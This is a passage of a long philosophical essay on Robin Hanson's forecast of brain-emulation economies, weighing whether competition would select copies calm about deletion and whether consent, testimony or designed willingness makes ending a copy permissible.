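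Retired copies would also accumulate quickly. A machine that always runs one-hour copies produces a thousand of them in six weeks of subjective time, enough to fill a second machine even if they run at a thousandth of the speed. If such copies did all the work, ran a thousand times faster than humans, and the economy doubled every month, which is roughly Hanson's guess, there would eventually be about a million retired copies for every working one, provided nobody deleted any. The table shows what keeping them all would require.

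| What happens to finished copies | Hardware they need for each working mind | Life each one gets per calendar year |
|---|---|---|
| They run at a thousandth of working speed | As much as about 1,050 working minds | One year |
| They run at a millionth | As much as about one working mind | Nine hours |
| They run at a billionth | 0.1 to 0.2 percent of a working mind | Half a minute |
| They are on pause | At most about 0.1 percent of a working mind | None |

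This economy therefore could not support a comfortable retirement for every copy. Running each retired copy for even nine hours a year would double hardware costs, and a lineage that deleted its copies would soon outgrow one that paid those costs. But a lineage that deletes its copies has an advantage of only about 0.1 percent over one that pauses them. At that rate, minds willing to be deleted would need about 4,600 rounds of copying to grow from 1 percent of the population to half. If each round took a month, this would take nearly four centuries, and Hanson expects the era to last a year or two.

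Competition might even favour pausing copies over deleting them. If copies that expect deletion spend their last five minutes pleading, and copies that expect to be saved keep working, the employer gains far more from keeping the files than the storage costs. An employer who promises to keep them can also hire talented people who would refuse to be deleted. That would remove most of the disadvantage of being unwilling to end, so competition would do little to select for acceptance. But the copies have to believe the promise. A copy that doubts anyone will ever restart it may plead just as hard, and then minds that are calm about stopping would still do better, whether or not the employer keeps their files.

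Deletion is more useful when the copy has learned a secret. Hanson suggests using short-lived copies in auditing, counselling and police work. For example, a copy could read through someone's private records, report only whether it found a crime, and then end. Keeping the copy's file would leave the secrets where a thief or a later government could find them. Encryption would help, but somebody would have to hold the key. Minds willing to end would have an advantage in these jobs, though such jobs are only part of the economy.

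Slate Star Codex gives another use for deletion. Thousands of copies could pool their retirement savings, and then all but one, chosen at random, would disappear. The survivor would be thousands of times richer than any copy could have been alone. This would appeal to a mind that cares only that some branch of it has a good life, but it would not help that mind's lineage grow, since the survivor would spend the money on retirement. The others could also be paused instead of deleted, and the survivor would be almost as rich.

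### Taxes, bans and world government

Hanson analysed a market with little regulation, and the bioethicist James Hughes objected to that in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The two argued about it by email in 2006. Hanson said he was describing a baseline, as economists usually do before they consider policies, and was not recommending it. Hughes thought a society could choose which traits to reward. It could limit working hours, forbid drugs that make workers loyal, and require every upload to spend at least 30 percent of its computing time on itself. He also favoured limits on copying.

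Hanson replied that keeping wages far above the cost of running an upload would prevent most uploads from ever existing, and that stopping selection would also require strict limits on copies of any one person. People would be very tempted to break such rules. Suppose it costs $1 a year to run an upload, and the law sets its wage at $100. John Smith, an upload whose business needs 10,000 workers, would have to pay them $1 million a year. If he secretly ran 10,000 copies of himself instead, he would pay $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers, and his copies probably wouldn't report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to examine every computer that could run an upload efficiently, and every country would have to take part. Hughes agreed that this would take global governance, but he expected surveillance to become cheaper, as it has for catching speeding drivers, and wanted voters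 to decide how much of it to accept.

Employers would find a law requiring them to keep each copy's final state much easier to accept than a high minimum wage. John Smith saves 99 percent of his wage bill by evading the minimum wage, but an employer who illegally deletes copies saves about 0.1 percent on hardware. Most employers would have little reason to take the risk. Employers with secrets to protect would have more reason, and they would be hard to catch because a deleted copy can't report them.

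Taxes could also change what selection favours. Hanson's 1994 article recommended taxing uploads and copies rather than banning them, and giving the money to people who would otherwise lose out. A fixed tax on each new copy would raise costs proportionally most for the shortest-lived copies. A tax equal to the cost of running a mind for an hour would double the running cost of a one-hour copy, wiping out the lower end of the twofold or threefold saving that Hanson expects from such copies, but would add almost nothing to the cost of a copy that ran for ten years. Employers would then use fewer copies and keep them longer. Evasion would still be a problem, because the tax would give John Smith another reason to hide his computers.

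All these measures are vulnerable to a country that refuses to join. Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* that when a culture adopted policies that stopped growth, development continued elsewhere, and its rivals could eventually invade it or force it to reform. A singleton, his term for a world order with one independent agent at the highest level, would have no such rivals, and he thinks it could control even the direction of evolution. Hughes ended the debate by recommending an earlier Bostrom essay, "The Future of Human Evolution", which describes a future in which minds that have given up everything that makes life meaningful outcompete the rest. Hughes says Bostrom thinks the drawbacks of banning the technology would be too great and prefers a singleton, which could be a democracy, a dictatorship, an AI or a moral code that everyone follows. Hughes doubted that most people would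 want to live under a dictatorship or a super-AI, or would trust a moral code to stop those who broke it.

A moral code against deletion would be the gentlest kind of singleton but the easiest to undermine, because selection starts from the few people who don't share it. A world government could ban deletion, but it could just as easily require it. Enforcing a ban might also depend on the attitude the ban was meant to discourage. Shulman's treaty inspectors regularly return to a saved state so that they can't carry off a country's secrets, and the minds best suited to that job are those that accept losing what happened since.

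### If artificial intelligence comes first

Hanson's scenario requires emulations to arrive before other kinds of AI are halfway to human ability. He defended this order on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show. He had asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in twenty years, and the typical answer was 5 to 10 percent. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. He thought emulation could come sooner because it requires fewer new ideas and mostly needs better scans, cheaper computers and more models of brain cells. Rutt, the host, expected AI to come first because partly finished AI is already useful, which attracts investors, and because AI need not inherit human limits such as a working memory that holds about seven items. Hanson answered that his scenario could still happen in the jobs emulations did best, as long as those were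 a large share of all jobs.

By 2026 it looked unlikely that emulation would arrive before AI, as Hanson had expected. The Allen Institute estimated that May that a human emulation was still a few decades away, while AI had advanced much faster than Hanson had extrapolated. For emulation to come first, progress in AI would have to stall for a long time. If AI does get there first, employers may have little use for copied people, and the pressure to accept ending will mostly disappear. People might still upload to live longer, which Hanson mentioned as a possible reason for investing in the technology. But customers who pay to avoid death are a poor starting point for a population that is calm about deletion. The argument from competition still applies wherever someone can copy workers and choose among them, because the workers who suit the job will multiply. This would be true of AI systems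 as well, but a system that never had a human fear of death wouldn't need selection to remove it.

### Belief or behaviour

If selection happens, it acts on what minds do. As Shulman recognised, minds can be equally willing to end for different reasons. If they did the same work, the market would multiply them at the same rate, so the mix of beliefs would depend on which people engineers happened to scan first and how trainers had treated them.

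Beliefs about survival might matter at the beginning, when people choose whether to be uploaded. In Hanson's scenario, the first emulations come from people at the peak of their careers who volunteer to have their brains destroyed. Most people who think this would kill them won't volunteer unless they are already dying, so the volunteers will mostly be people who think they would survive it. But a volunteer who expects to survive because the upload succeeds them could still think that a copy with no successor dies.

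A copy might be calm without accepting that it will end. Everyone the employer copies remembers a life in which she always carried on, because the copies that ended left no memories. She may have started a thousand short-lived copies and gone home for dinner every time. The next copy remembers all those dinners, so it might be calm because it expects to go home for dinner too. The employer could encourage this expectation by not telling copies which branch they are. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't distinguish from reality, so hiding that information should not be difficult.

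Behaviour could also change belief. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld predicts that emulations will care more about animals because they have no reason to farm them. He bases this on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people adjust their beliefs to fit what they do. The same theory suggests that a mind that starts and ends copies every day will come to believe that this is harmless. Oesterheld thinks strong competition could lead emulations to treat the whole lineage as what matters morally, as some people care more about saving a species than about each animal in it, though they would still want at least one copy to survive. He is cautious, partly because he expects more regulation than Hanson does, and says his arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most.

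To find out what calm copies believed, someone would have to offer them choices that ordinary work doesn't.

| Choice offered to the copy | Thinks ending isn't death if a sibling lives | Thinks it is death but is loyal to its lineage | Obeys without having a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free pause instead of deletion | Hardly minds which | Takes the pause | Asks what the employer prefers |
| Deletion as a small favour to a stranger, with a sibling still running | Agrees | Refuses | Does as it is told |
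| Deletion along with every other branch and backup, to save its country | Expects to die | May agree if it loves its country as well | Does as it is told |

The choices would have to be real, with each answer followed by the promised deletion or pause. The copy would also have to believe that its employer couldn't punish it for answering honestly. Hanson describes a "safe", a sealed computer that lets out only a yes or no, which could hide the copy's reasons from its employer. But a lineage that had done well for many generations by giving reassuring answers might keep giving them inside the safe.

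## Whether a forecast of acceptance is a reason to accept

A forecast that emulations will accept copying and ending could mean that they will say they accept it, that they will believe it is harmless, or that they will be right about that. A lineage may give reassuring answers without believing them, or sincerely believe them and be wrong. Hanson's economic argument mostly supports predictions about what emulations will say and do. It gives some support to predictions about what they will believe, since sincere calm may be easier to keep up than pretended calm. It doesn't show that they will be right, and Hanson doesn't claim that it does.

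### What Hanson predicts and what he leaves open

In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson lists common questions about emulations, such as whether an emulation of him would be conscious and whether it would be him or somebody else. He calls them fascinating but sets them aside, because people have neglected the question of what would actually happen. He again compares a short-lived copy to a guest at a party she won't remember. Late in the night, she could decide that she is a new creature who is about to die, and rebel, or she could think that tomorrow's person is just her without the memory. Hanson predicts that emulations will take the calmer view, "not because it's philosophically correct" but because it lets them get along in a world that selects for it.

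Even the belief may be shallow. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers a life of leisure because nearly all the copies that did the work left no memories. An audience member thought such people would eventually notice what was going on. Hanson answered that they would be "kind of fooling themselves" and would know the truth if asked, much as people today talk themselves into going to work every morning. He was talking about memories of leisure, but a copy could treat its own ending the same way, saying at 9:55 that it was only going to forget an hour but admitting otherwise if a friend pressed it.

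Hanson (1998), in *Uploading*, a message to an internet mailing list, complained that discussions of uploading always put the reader in a future showroom, where a salesman offers a copying service and the customer has only abstract philosophy to go on. Real customers, he argued, could talk to uploads and their copies, read about their experiences, and consult something like a consumer magazine. They would know how much fun uploads have, how much pain they suffer and how much they earn. Hanson expected the question "is it me?" to matter less than the one a parent asks, which is whether the new creature will have a good life.

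Harvey Newstrom, another member of the list, objected that most people who wanted to upload were trying to outlive their bodies, not to have offspring. If the process destroyed the body, he said, they needed to know beforehand whether it would extend their lives or end them. Hanson replied that this case would be unusual. He expected the earliest uploads to be frozen patients with little hope of getting a body back, and he thought that later methods probably wouldn't destroy the brain. He added that people might sacrifice a lot, and might even "die", to create someone else.

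Hanson's later talk weakens that reply. In it he expects the first scans to destroy the brains of living volunteers, so Newstrom's question would matter to all of them. The parent's question also applies more easily to making a copy than to ending one. A parent who asks whether the one-hour copy will have a good life has to consider that it will last an hour. Hanson's calm emulations avoid this worry by thinking of the copy as part of themselves, so they have answered the question he expected to fade.

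### A poll of the survivors

Suppose 200 of 1,000 minds accept copying and ending. In each round, the market turns every accepting mind into ten, while the others stay as they are.

| | Minds that accept | Minds that refuse | Share that accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one round | 2,000 | 800 | 71% |
| After two rounds | 20,000 | 800 | 96% |

After the second round, a poll would find near-unanimous acceptance even though nobody has changed their mind. The 800 people who refused at the start still refuse, and the 20,000 who now accept inherited their opinion from the original 200. A pollster who had not seen the earlier rounds might mistake this for the end of a long debate.

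Reversing the incentives shows how little the result depends on who is right. If the market had multiplied the refusers instead, there would be 8,000 of them after one round, and acceptance would have fallen from 20 percent to about 2 percent, even though the arguments for and against it would be the same.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that ending a one-hour copy is harmless, and then hears that 96 percent of emulations believe it is harmless. If the market would have produced this figure whether or not ending the copy is harmless, she should still think the chance is 40 percent. The original 20 percent might be some evidence, because those minds formed their opinions before anyone copied them. For the same reason, counting each lineage once would be better than counting each copy.

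Hanson gives a real example of such a poll in the talk, though he uses it to make a different point. A questioner asked whether emulations would see through their situation, and Hanson replied by asking why the subsistence farmers of a thousand years ago didn't give up. His answer was that farmers who gave up "didn't last very long", while the rest learned to cope. He is right that people adapt to hard lives, but the contentment of those who remain isn't good evidence of how bearable life was if those who found it unbearable are missing.

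The pollster could learn more by going back to the 800. If 300 of them now accepted ending, she could find out whether an argument or the rent had changed their minds. The 96 percent is still useful for some purposes. If 20,000 minds are content and 800 are frightened, a government deciding how to spend money on comfort should know that. But it is a mistake to treat the number of contented minds as the number of independent judgments about what happens to a copy at 10:00.

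### What copies could tell us

The customers Hanson described in 1998 would rely on people who had already gone through the process. In a story from Julian Baggini's 2005 book *The Pig that Wants to be Eaten*, which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi reproduces, Stelios regularly travels by teletransporter. Someone has sued, claiming that the machine murders its passengers and replaces them with clones. Stelios finds this absurd, since he has used it dozens of times and doesn't feel dead. He also wonders how someone who is able to sue can think the machine killed him. Yet as Stelios prepares to press the button again, he wonders for a second whether he is about to commit suicide.

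He can't answer that from his dozens of trips. The man who steps out will remember stepping in and feel fine whether the machine moves people or kills them and builds duplicates. The same problem applies to the thousand uploads whose word wouldn't reassure Chalmers. An article in Utah State Magazine describes a machine with a switch that lets a traveller stranded on Mars choose whether it destroys or saves his body as it sends him to Earth. The person who arrives on Earth would give the same happy report either way.

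The problem would remain even if there were a hidden fact about who survived. Parfit imagines how someone who believes in such a fact might think about dividing into two people, Lefty and Righty. Suppose he survives as Righty. Lefty would sincerely claim to be him too, and the woman who loved him might believe Lefty. She and the two men could question one another for years without finding out which claim was true.

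So the testimony of copies can't show which theory is right, but it could be very useful to someone who already accepts one. If relation R is what matters, then what matters about an upload is whether it has the memories, intentions and character of the original, and a long conversation would be a good way to find out. If the upload couldn't remember its sister's name, a follower of Parfit would count that against it. But for someone who thinks that she is an animal, nothing the upload says could be evidence about whether she has survived.

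Testimony could also show what the life is like, including whether the copying hurts, whether the copy is confused at first and whether it wishes it had never been made. The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different doubt about this kind of testimony. In her example, told on the Oxford University Press blog, all your friends have become vampires. They say they would never go back, and that you will have to join them to know what it is like. In a passage quoted by The Marginalian (2017), Paul says that relying only on their word is suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

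An unedited copy's report is better evidence than a vampire's because the copy starts with exactly the same preferences as the person deciding. If the worker's own copy says at 9:30 that the hour is dull but bearable, she can expect to find it so herself. The copy's reports become a less reliable guide for her as it changes, and they stop being a guide if trainers have altered it to enjoy what it does. A report from a lineage that has been through a thousand rounds of selection is closer to a vampire's.

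Complaints from such a lineage would be stronger evidence than praise. When a market selects for calm minds, we should expect calm reports whether or not the work is pleasant and whether or not ending is death. Because the market selects against fear, a copy that says it is terrified is unlikely to be inventing the terror for its employer's benefit. Its terror would show that it was suffering, but not that its fear was correct.

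Deleted copies are among the most important witnesses to whether deletion is acceptable, but no one can interview them. If a worker started eight short-lived copies yesterday, a consumer magazine can interview the worker today. It could have interviewed the copies only before they were deleted, and only about what they expected. No copy can say afterwards that the ending was a mistake, so the absence of complaints from deleted copies is not evidence that deleting them was acceptable.

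### Fear and calm could both come from selection

People sometimes try to discredit a belief by explaining how it arose, which philosophers call a debunking argument. This kind of argument can be made against the emulations' calm. Minds that believed ending a short-lived copy is harmless did well, which is why the emulations believe it. Those minds would have done just as well if the belief were false, so the fact that the emulations hold it gives us no reason to think it is true.

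Competition can correct only errors that hurt whoever would otherwise multiply, so the argument doesn't apply to everything that emulations believe. A lineage that is wrong about the price of memory chips will lose money, so competition should leave mostly lineages with accurate beliefs about chips. But a lineage loses nothing by being wrong about whether deletion kills its copies. The mistake harms only the copy that is deleted, and by then the employer already has the contract notes.

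Parfit applies the same kind of argument to human beings. Animals without special concern for their own futures would be more likely to die before passing on their genes, so evolution would give us that concern whether or not it was justified. He says that thinking hard might "briefly" stun the concern, but that it would soon return. Even after he changed his view, he cared much more about his own future than about a stranger's.

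Parfit holds that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude neither supports the attitude nor counts against it. It only removes the argument that we must be right to have the attitude because everyone has it, since everyone would have it whether or not it was right. If we can't defend the human horror of death by pointing out that it is nearly universal, we can't defend emulations' calm about ending that way either, even in a future where all of them share it.

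We might try to choose between the two attitudes by asking which developed in more relevant conditions. Human fear developed among creatures that could not be copied or backed up, so losing a body always meant losing everything. It may therefore be a poor guide to the one-hour copy. The emulations' calm would develop among minds that forked every day, but the market would reward cheap labour, and familiarity with forks doesn't help if misunderstanding them has no consequences. In both cases, selection also works for the benefit of something other than the individual. It favours animals that fear death at the right times because this spreads their genes, and it would favour copies that don't fear death because this spreads their lineage.

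If neither attitude is evidence, only the arguments remain, and Parfit thinks they leave open the large question of whether we have reason to be specially concerned about our own futures. What he calls the Extreme Claim is that nobody has such a reason if there is no deep further fact about identity. The philosopher John Perry came close to this view. He held that you have some reason to prevent anyone's future pain, but that learning the pain will be yours gives you no extra reason unless it would interfere with your present projects. The Moderate Claim is that relation R does give you a reason for special concern.

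Parfit once defended the Moderate Claim by comparing the further fact to the sun and psychological continuity to a moon in the daytime sky. When we stop believing in the further fact, the sun sets, and the moon may be the brightest thing left. He later accepted that his opponents could reply that if only the further fact ever gave us reasons, we have none once we stop believing in it. He also rejected the argument that we can care specially about our future selves as we care about our children, partly because we don't anticipate our children's pain as we anticipate our own. He concluded that both his claim and his opponents' were defensible, and knew of no argument that refuted either.

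The Extreme Claim would remove the copy's special reason to fear 10:00, which might seem to favour deletion, but it would also remove the comfort that Hanson's emulations rely on. Neither the copy nor the worker would have any special reason to look forward to the worker's afternoon. Under the Moderate Claim, the copy's concern can depend on how closely the copy is linked to the minds that remain and to the future it would have had, which brings back the disagreement between Parfit and his critics.

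Debunking could also weaken most of the arguments about identity, because they rely on feelings about imaginary cases, such as the dread of torture that Williams describes or the sense that dividing can't be as bad as dying. Evolution may have produced those feelings too. Arguments from consistency are less vulnerable to debunking, because they don't require any particular feeling to be correct. For example, the comparison between restoring a backup and deleting a recent copy requires only that we judge similar losses alike.

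### Calling emulations our descendants

Caplan doubts that Hanson keeps his forecast separate from his philosophy. In a review on Econlib, he quotes the book's advice that readers who can't see the point of imagining the lives of their descendants should stop reading. Caplan takes "descendants" to mean biological humans, and he believes almost everyone else does too. Hanson uses the word for emulations and says very little about how biological humans would live. Caplan argues that a neutral writer would have divided the book evenly between emulations and biological humans.

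Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that Caplan's complaint was about language and emphasis. He said he was applying the social sciences to emulations, and that nobody could read a book that replaced every "people" with a phrase about machines that act like humans. He wrote little about biological humans because he expected very little to happen to them. Caplan found this bizarre. He replied that, on Hanson's own account, all of humanity would become rich and stop working almost overnight, and asked how happy they would be and how many children they would have. He thought Hanson's choice of subject made sense only if emulations are conscious.

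Hanson could fairly say that he was describing where the work and the population would be, which an economist can do without knowing whether anyone is conscious. Caplan isn't neutral either. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributes Caplan's wish for more pages about humans to Caplan's own view of robot consciousness. But Hanson revealed his views when Caplan asked him to rate some futures. In answers that Econlib published in 2016, Hanson repeated that he was an expert on facts and not on values, then gave scores from 0 to 10. He gave 2 to a future in which humans never develop AI of any kind and eventually die out naturally, and 5 to reaching the age of emulations. He lowered that 5 only to 4.9 if biological humans went extinct a year later, which someone who thought that emulations were unconscious machines could hardly do.

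Calling emulations "descendants" implies that they deserve our concern, but not that anyone survives as one, since your granddaughter is your descendant and isn't you. If anything, thinking of copies as family should make it harder to accept deleting them.

In *On Disowning Descendants*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares people who are appalled by his forecasts to parents who are thinking of disowning a child for refusing to fight in a war or for working for a cigarette company. He says such parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is one of their core values, or just an opinion they picked up in support of something deeper. Foragers despised the ways of farmers, and farmers despised industrial life. Before judging the age of emulations, Hanson wants readers to look at it as its residents would, find out what they enjoy and are proud of, and listen to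 their criticisms of us. If readers still want to disown them after that, he "cannot confidently say" that they are wrong.

This is good advice about how to form an opinion. A reader who does what Hanson asks might discover that her horror of short-lived copies is really a horror of cruelty, and that it disappears if the copies are comfortable. But the residents she listens to would be those who had survived competition, and that competition would have partly shaped their pride in their way of life. The reading-group post *Superintelligence 18* summarises Bostrom's warning that evolution doesn't guarantee progress and that good things that evolved in the past may not survive selection in new conditions. Later generations might describe the loss of a value as growing up, whether it disappeared because people realised it was mistaken or because those who held it could no longer afford computers.

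The feeling of kinship won't settle the question, because it may be mostly one-sided. In Overcoming Bias' *Fuller on Age of Em*, Hanson says that people identify much more with their ancestors than with equally distant descendants, so he expects that biological humans probably won't see emulations as basically the same as themselves.

Hanson later made a stronger appeal to descent in a 2023 essay, quoted and criticised in On Memetics' *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024). He calls future human-level AIs "literally our descendants" and says that fighting them for their strangeness would be a huge evolutionary mistake, because natural selection doesn't favour preferring one's own generation. This is true in the sense that such a preference tends not to spread, but that gives someone a reason to drop it only if she cares more about her kind spreading than about whatever the preference protects.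 Hanson was clearer about this condition in his talk, where he advised people to raise children who will suit the new world if they want those children to win in it.

### When reflection is a better guide

Reflection doesn't automatically do better than competition. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, and often treat morality as a contest for status. Some philosophers have proposed that humanity should spend centuries, or a million years, working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a large scale. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, called the proposal "spectacularly bad". Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, argues that competition between groups drove the rise of large-scale cooperation, which most people are glad to have. But he also warns against fixing a society's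 values too early, and wants it to stay open to variation. A market that leaves 800 refusers among 20,800 minds has lost most of its variation on this subject.

Reflection is the better guide only if the minds doing it can refuse. Hanson says in his talk that when people live at subsistence, what they want has much less effect on what happens, because anyone who doesn't do what survival requires disappears and is replaced. Slate Star Codex's *Studies On Slack* (2020) compares evolution under perfectly intense competition to water that settles in a small puddle beside a deep pit because it can't flow uphill over the low ridge between them. A lineage that stopped deleting copies for a year to think about it might find a better way to work, such as one that attracted talented people who refuse deletion. If a rival took its computers during that year, no one would learn what it had found. Guaranteeing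 each mind enough computing time to live on, whatever it decides, would let the lineage survive the year.

The people who ask the question and teach the arguments also shouldn't profit from the answer. The salesman in Hanson's imaginary showroom would, and so would an employer who saves money by deleting copies. On the other side, human lawyers who would lose their clients to a thousand copies have a motive to call deletion murder, as does a company that sells storage for paused minds. A panel could pay its members the same amount whatever they concluded, and disclose who funded it.

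Finally, each mind should hear the best case against its own view from someone who finds that case convincing. A calm emulation should hear that the copy that was ended had forty good years ahead of it, and a frightened human being should hear Parfit's argument about division. Emulations could do this much more rigorously than we can. Someone could start two copies of an undecided mind, give one the arguments for acceptance and the other the arguments against, and then give each copy the other set. If the copies ended up disagreeing, the order of the arguments would have influenced them more than the content. With enough pairs, researchers could find out which arguments move people in either order. They would have to promise beforehand to keep all the copies running, since otherwise each copy would have a stake in the answer.

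Backups would let a later society consult minds that competition had pushed aside. If the 800 refusers could no longer afford to run, but someone had kept their files, that society could restart them, pay their costs and ask what they thought of it. It could also restart an ancestor of a successful lineage from a backup made before the first round of copying, and let her question her descendants. She might come to agree with them after a year of argument, or she might be horrified. Either way, her opinion would not result from the selection that produced theirs, though she would still have an evolved fear of death.

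## Whether consent makes it permissible to end a copy

Suppose a copy has heard the best arguments on both sides and is still willing to be deleted. An employer who deletes it can then argue that the copy agreed, a defence that doesn't seem to depend on any theory of identity. The defence looks strongest if the worker accepted the whole plan before she was copied, the copy remembers accepting it, and the copy would never have existed if she had refused.

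### Agreeing on behalf of a later mind

If both branches continue the worker's life, she consented to something that would happen to her, as a patient does before surgery. But if the copy is a new person, she consented on behalf of someone who didn't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that it may be unclear whether an exact copy continues the original's life or is a new person. So the defence depends on a theory of identity, at least while it rests on the worker's consent.

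The copy's memory of signing doesn't remove the difficulty, since it would have the same memory if an engineer had made up the scene and added it to the file. The memory is still evidence of what the copy wants. At 9:00 the copy has all the worker's values and knows everything she was told, so if she was sincere, it almost certainly agrees too. But knowing what someone wants doesn't give another person the authority to decide for them. A man may correctly predict that his twin would give a kidney to their cousin, but surgeons would still have to ask the twin.

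People rely on advance instructions mainly for times when they can't answer, such as when they are unconscious. The copy is awake for the whole hour, so the employer can take a few seconds to ask it.

Bostrom and Shulman give some support to the idea that the worker's promises bind the copy. They suggest that related instances of an AI may share rights and responsibilities, such as those involving intellectual property and reputation. Society already holds people responsible for what they did decades ago, and two recent copies may have more in common than a person has with her much younger self. By the same reasoning, it seems fair to expect the copy to finish the contract by ten because the worker promised it would. It is much less clear that her promise could make it permissible to end the copy.

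### An objection at 9:59

The case of the copy that thinks of a novel at 9:40 and asks to be spared at 9:59 raises a puzzle about who survives and the more practical question of whether the employer may still end the copy.

Ordinary practice favours the copy if it refuses to be ended despite earlier consent. A patient who has signed a consent form may still refuse the operation the next day. If a singer walks out on a contract, a court will usually make her pay damages but won't force her to sing. The more an agreement demands of someone's body or life, the less willing we are to hold them to it if they now refuse.

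The employer could reply that the worker knew copies sometimes panic and asked him to ignore it, like a patient who tells her dentist to carry on if she flinches. But the patient will probably be glad the next day that the dentist carried on. The copy that objected will no longer exist by then, so only the worker could be glad.

The employer could also say that if copies were free to back out, nobody would pay to make them, and many worthwhile hours would never happen. This argument would be serious if respecting an objection were expensive, but the employer can pause the copy at almost no cost. Someone could restart it later and ask again once it is calmer. If it had only panicked, it could then agree to end. An employer who deletes a protesting copy instead of pausing it can't claim that the bargain required it. A copy that has learned a dangerous secret is a harder case.

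Bostrom and Shulman suggest another safeguard for minds that someone might alter, which is to let an earlier saved state review the effects of a change and approve or veto it. The employer could adapt this by starting another copy from the 9:00 file, telling it about the novel, and asking whether it still thinks the deletion should go ahead. This copy would know more than the worker did at 8:59, but it would have less at stake than the copy that thought of the novel. Somebody would also then have to retire, pause or delete it.

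A worker who makes many copies of herself can't treat their objections as unforeseen. Suppose one copy in a hundred objects to being ended, and she makes 2,000 a year. After the first year, she knows that about twenty of the copies she agrees to end each year will object. If the rule is to pause those copies, there will be about twenty more to store each year. If the rule is to ignore their objections, she is agreeing to deletions she knows they will oppose. Either way, her employer has a reason to search her saved states for one whose copies never object.

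### Owing one's existence to a bargain

The copy exists only because of the agreement. The employer might say that if the copy's hour was pleasant, it gained an hour of life and lost nothing, since it would otherwise never have lived.

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) considers a similar defence of creating artificial servants, which relies on the principle that an act can be wrong only if it leaves someone worse off overall. Bales rejects this principle. Even if nobody ends up worse off, it can be wrong to break a promise, or for a man to change his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child's life may be better than no life at all, but Bales and Kavka agree that the couple act wrongly.

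Bales explains this with an account by Smolkin, on which parents wrong a child if they bring it into a life that lacks some of the central goods a person needs to flourish. The slave child lacks autonomy throughout its life. Whether the one-hour copy lacks such goods depends on when its life began. If it began at 9:00, the copy has no time for friendship, achievement, or almost anything else that makes a life go well. If the copy continues the worker's life, it has already had thirty-five years of these things.

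In any case, once the copy exists, never having existed is no longer the relevant alternative. At 9:59 the employer can delete it, pause it or let it run, and the benefit of having made it is in the past. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) quotes a similar example from Schwitzgebel. If he steals $1,000 from a colleague, he can't justify the theft by saying he once helped her get a large pay rise. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (Schwitzgebel and Garza, 2015) argues that making a mind probably increases what we owe it, just as having a child gives a parent duties that strangers don't have.

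The bargain also involves a conflict of interest, because the worker negotiates for both branches but only one of them gets the afternoon. We could test whether the terms are fair by having the employer put the two minds in identical rooms at 9:00 and draw lots at 10:00 to decide which one goes home. If the worker will sign only on condition that she is the one who goes home, she is giving up someone else's future rather than her own. If she accepts the lottery, she is willing to take the copy's place, although her acceptance doesn't commit the copy to staying willing.

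### Minds designed to be glad to serve

An employer could try to avoid objections by making minds that never object. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots as intelligent as we are that want to serve human ends. Most of the few philosophers who had discussed the idea before him thought it would be a new form of slavery. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, identify two strands in his argument. If the servants enjoy their work, a utilitarian has little reason to object. If their wish to serve would survive careful reflection, they have also chosen their own lives, much like a human employee who likes washing dishes. Petersen does not defend designing robots to sacrifice themselves.

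Schwitzgebel and Garza disagree, and they are especially worried about minds designed to die cheerfully. Their example is a talking cow that introduces itself to a diner as the dish of the day and is offended when he orders a salad. The cow consents and would enjoy its role, but it troubles them that the cow values its life less than the diners' dinner when it has as strong a claim to live as they do. They blame its makers for this and propose that any AI with a human's moral status should properly appreciate its own worth.

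Whether a willing copy fails this test depends on what it thinks it is giving up. A copy that believes it will die at 10:00 and agrees anyway, to save an employer a few cents, is like the cow. A copy that thinks it will only lose an hour of memories may value itself as highly as anyone does, even if it is mistaken about identity and so about what deletion does. A copy that agrees out of loyalty to its lineage is harder to judge. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that people can admirably die for their country or their children, so they could admire a copy that died to save its lineage, but probably not one that died to increase its lineage's profits.

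Schwitzgebel and Garza find their Sun Probe case more difficult. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft built to dive into the Sun and send back scientific data. It begins the three-day dive as soon as it wakes. It is ecstatic, knows how it came to feel that way, and approves. The mission is worthwhile, so Sun Probe doesn't obviously undervalue itself. They compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with loving robot parents, goes to school, gradually chooses a career in solar science, and finally makes the same dive with the same feelings. They think Second Probe's choice is more its own because it had a chance to consider other ways of living. So they also propose that a mind able to reflect on its values should get the time and experience to explore other values and perhaps change its mind.

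An emulation of someone who grew up as a human being is more like Second Probe. The original had parents, disappointments and arguments with friends before anyone copied her. An hour is far too short for her copy to rethink its life, but the copy inherits all the thinking she did. If Shulman's trainers then edit the file until its copies are glad to end, those copies are more like Sun Probe.

### Whether anyone chooses their starting values

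Petersen's defenders can reply that nobody chooses the values they start with. The worker got her fear of death from her genes and parents, just as a robot gets its lack of fear from an engineer, and we don't usually say that her wish to stay alive counts for less because of where it came from.

Bales accepts that outside causes don't in themselves make a desire less one's own. He chooses a hard case for his view, imagining servants that are happy, free to leave, and never asked to do anything immoral. They are as intelligent as we are but have no desires unrelated to serving. He still thinks their makers violate their autonomy, meaning their capacity to govern themselves, because everything such a servant wants depends on what some human wants. It vacuums because somebody wants a clean room, and if that person stopped caring about the room, the servant would too.

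He also thinks the history of a desire matters, and illustrates this with a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is more relaxed, until a dean hypnotises her to make her psychologically like Ann. Afterwards the two women want the same things, but only Ann seems to be running her own life.

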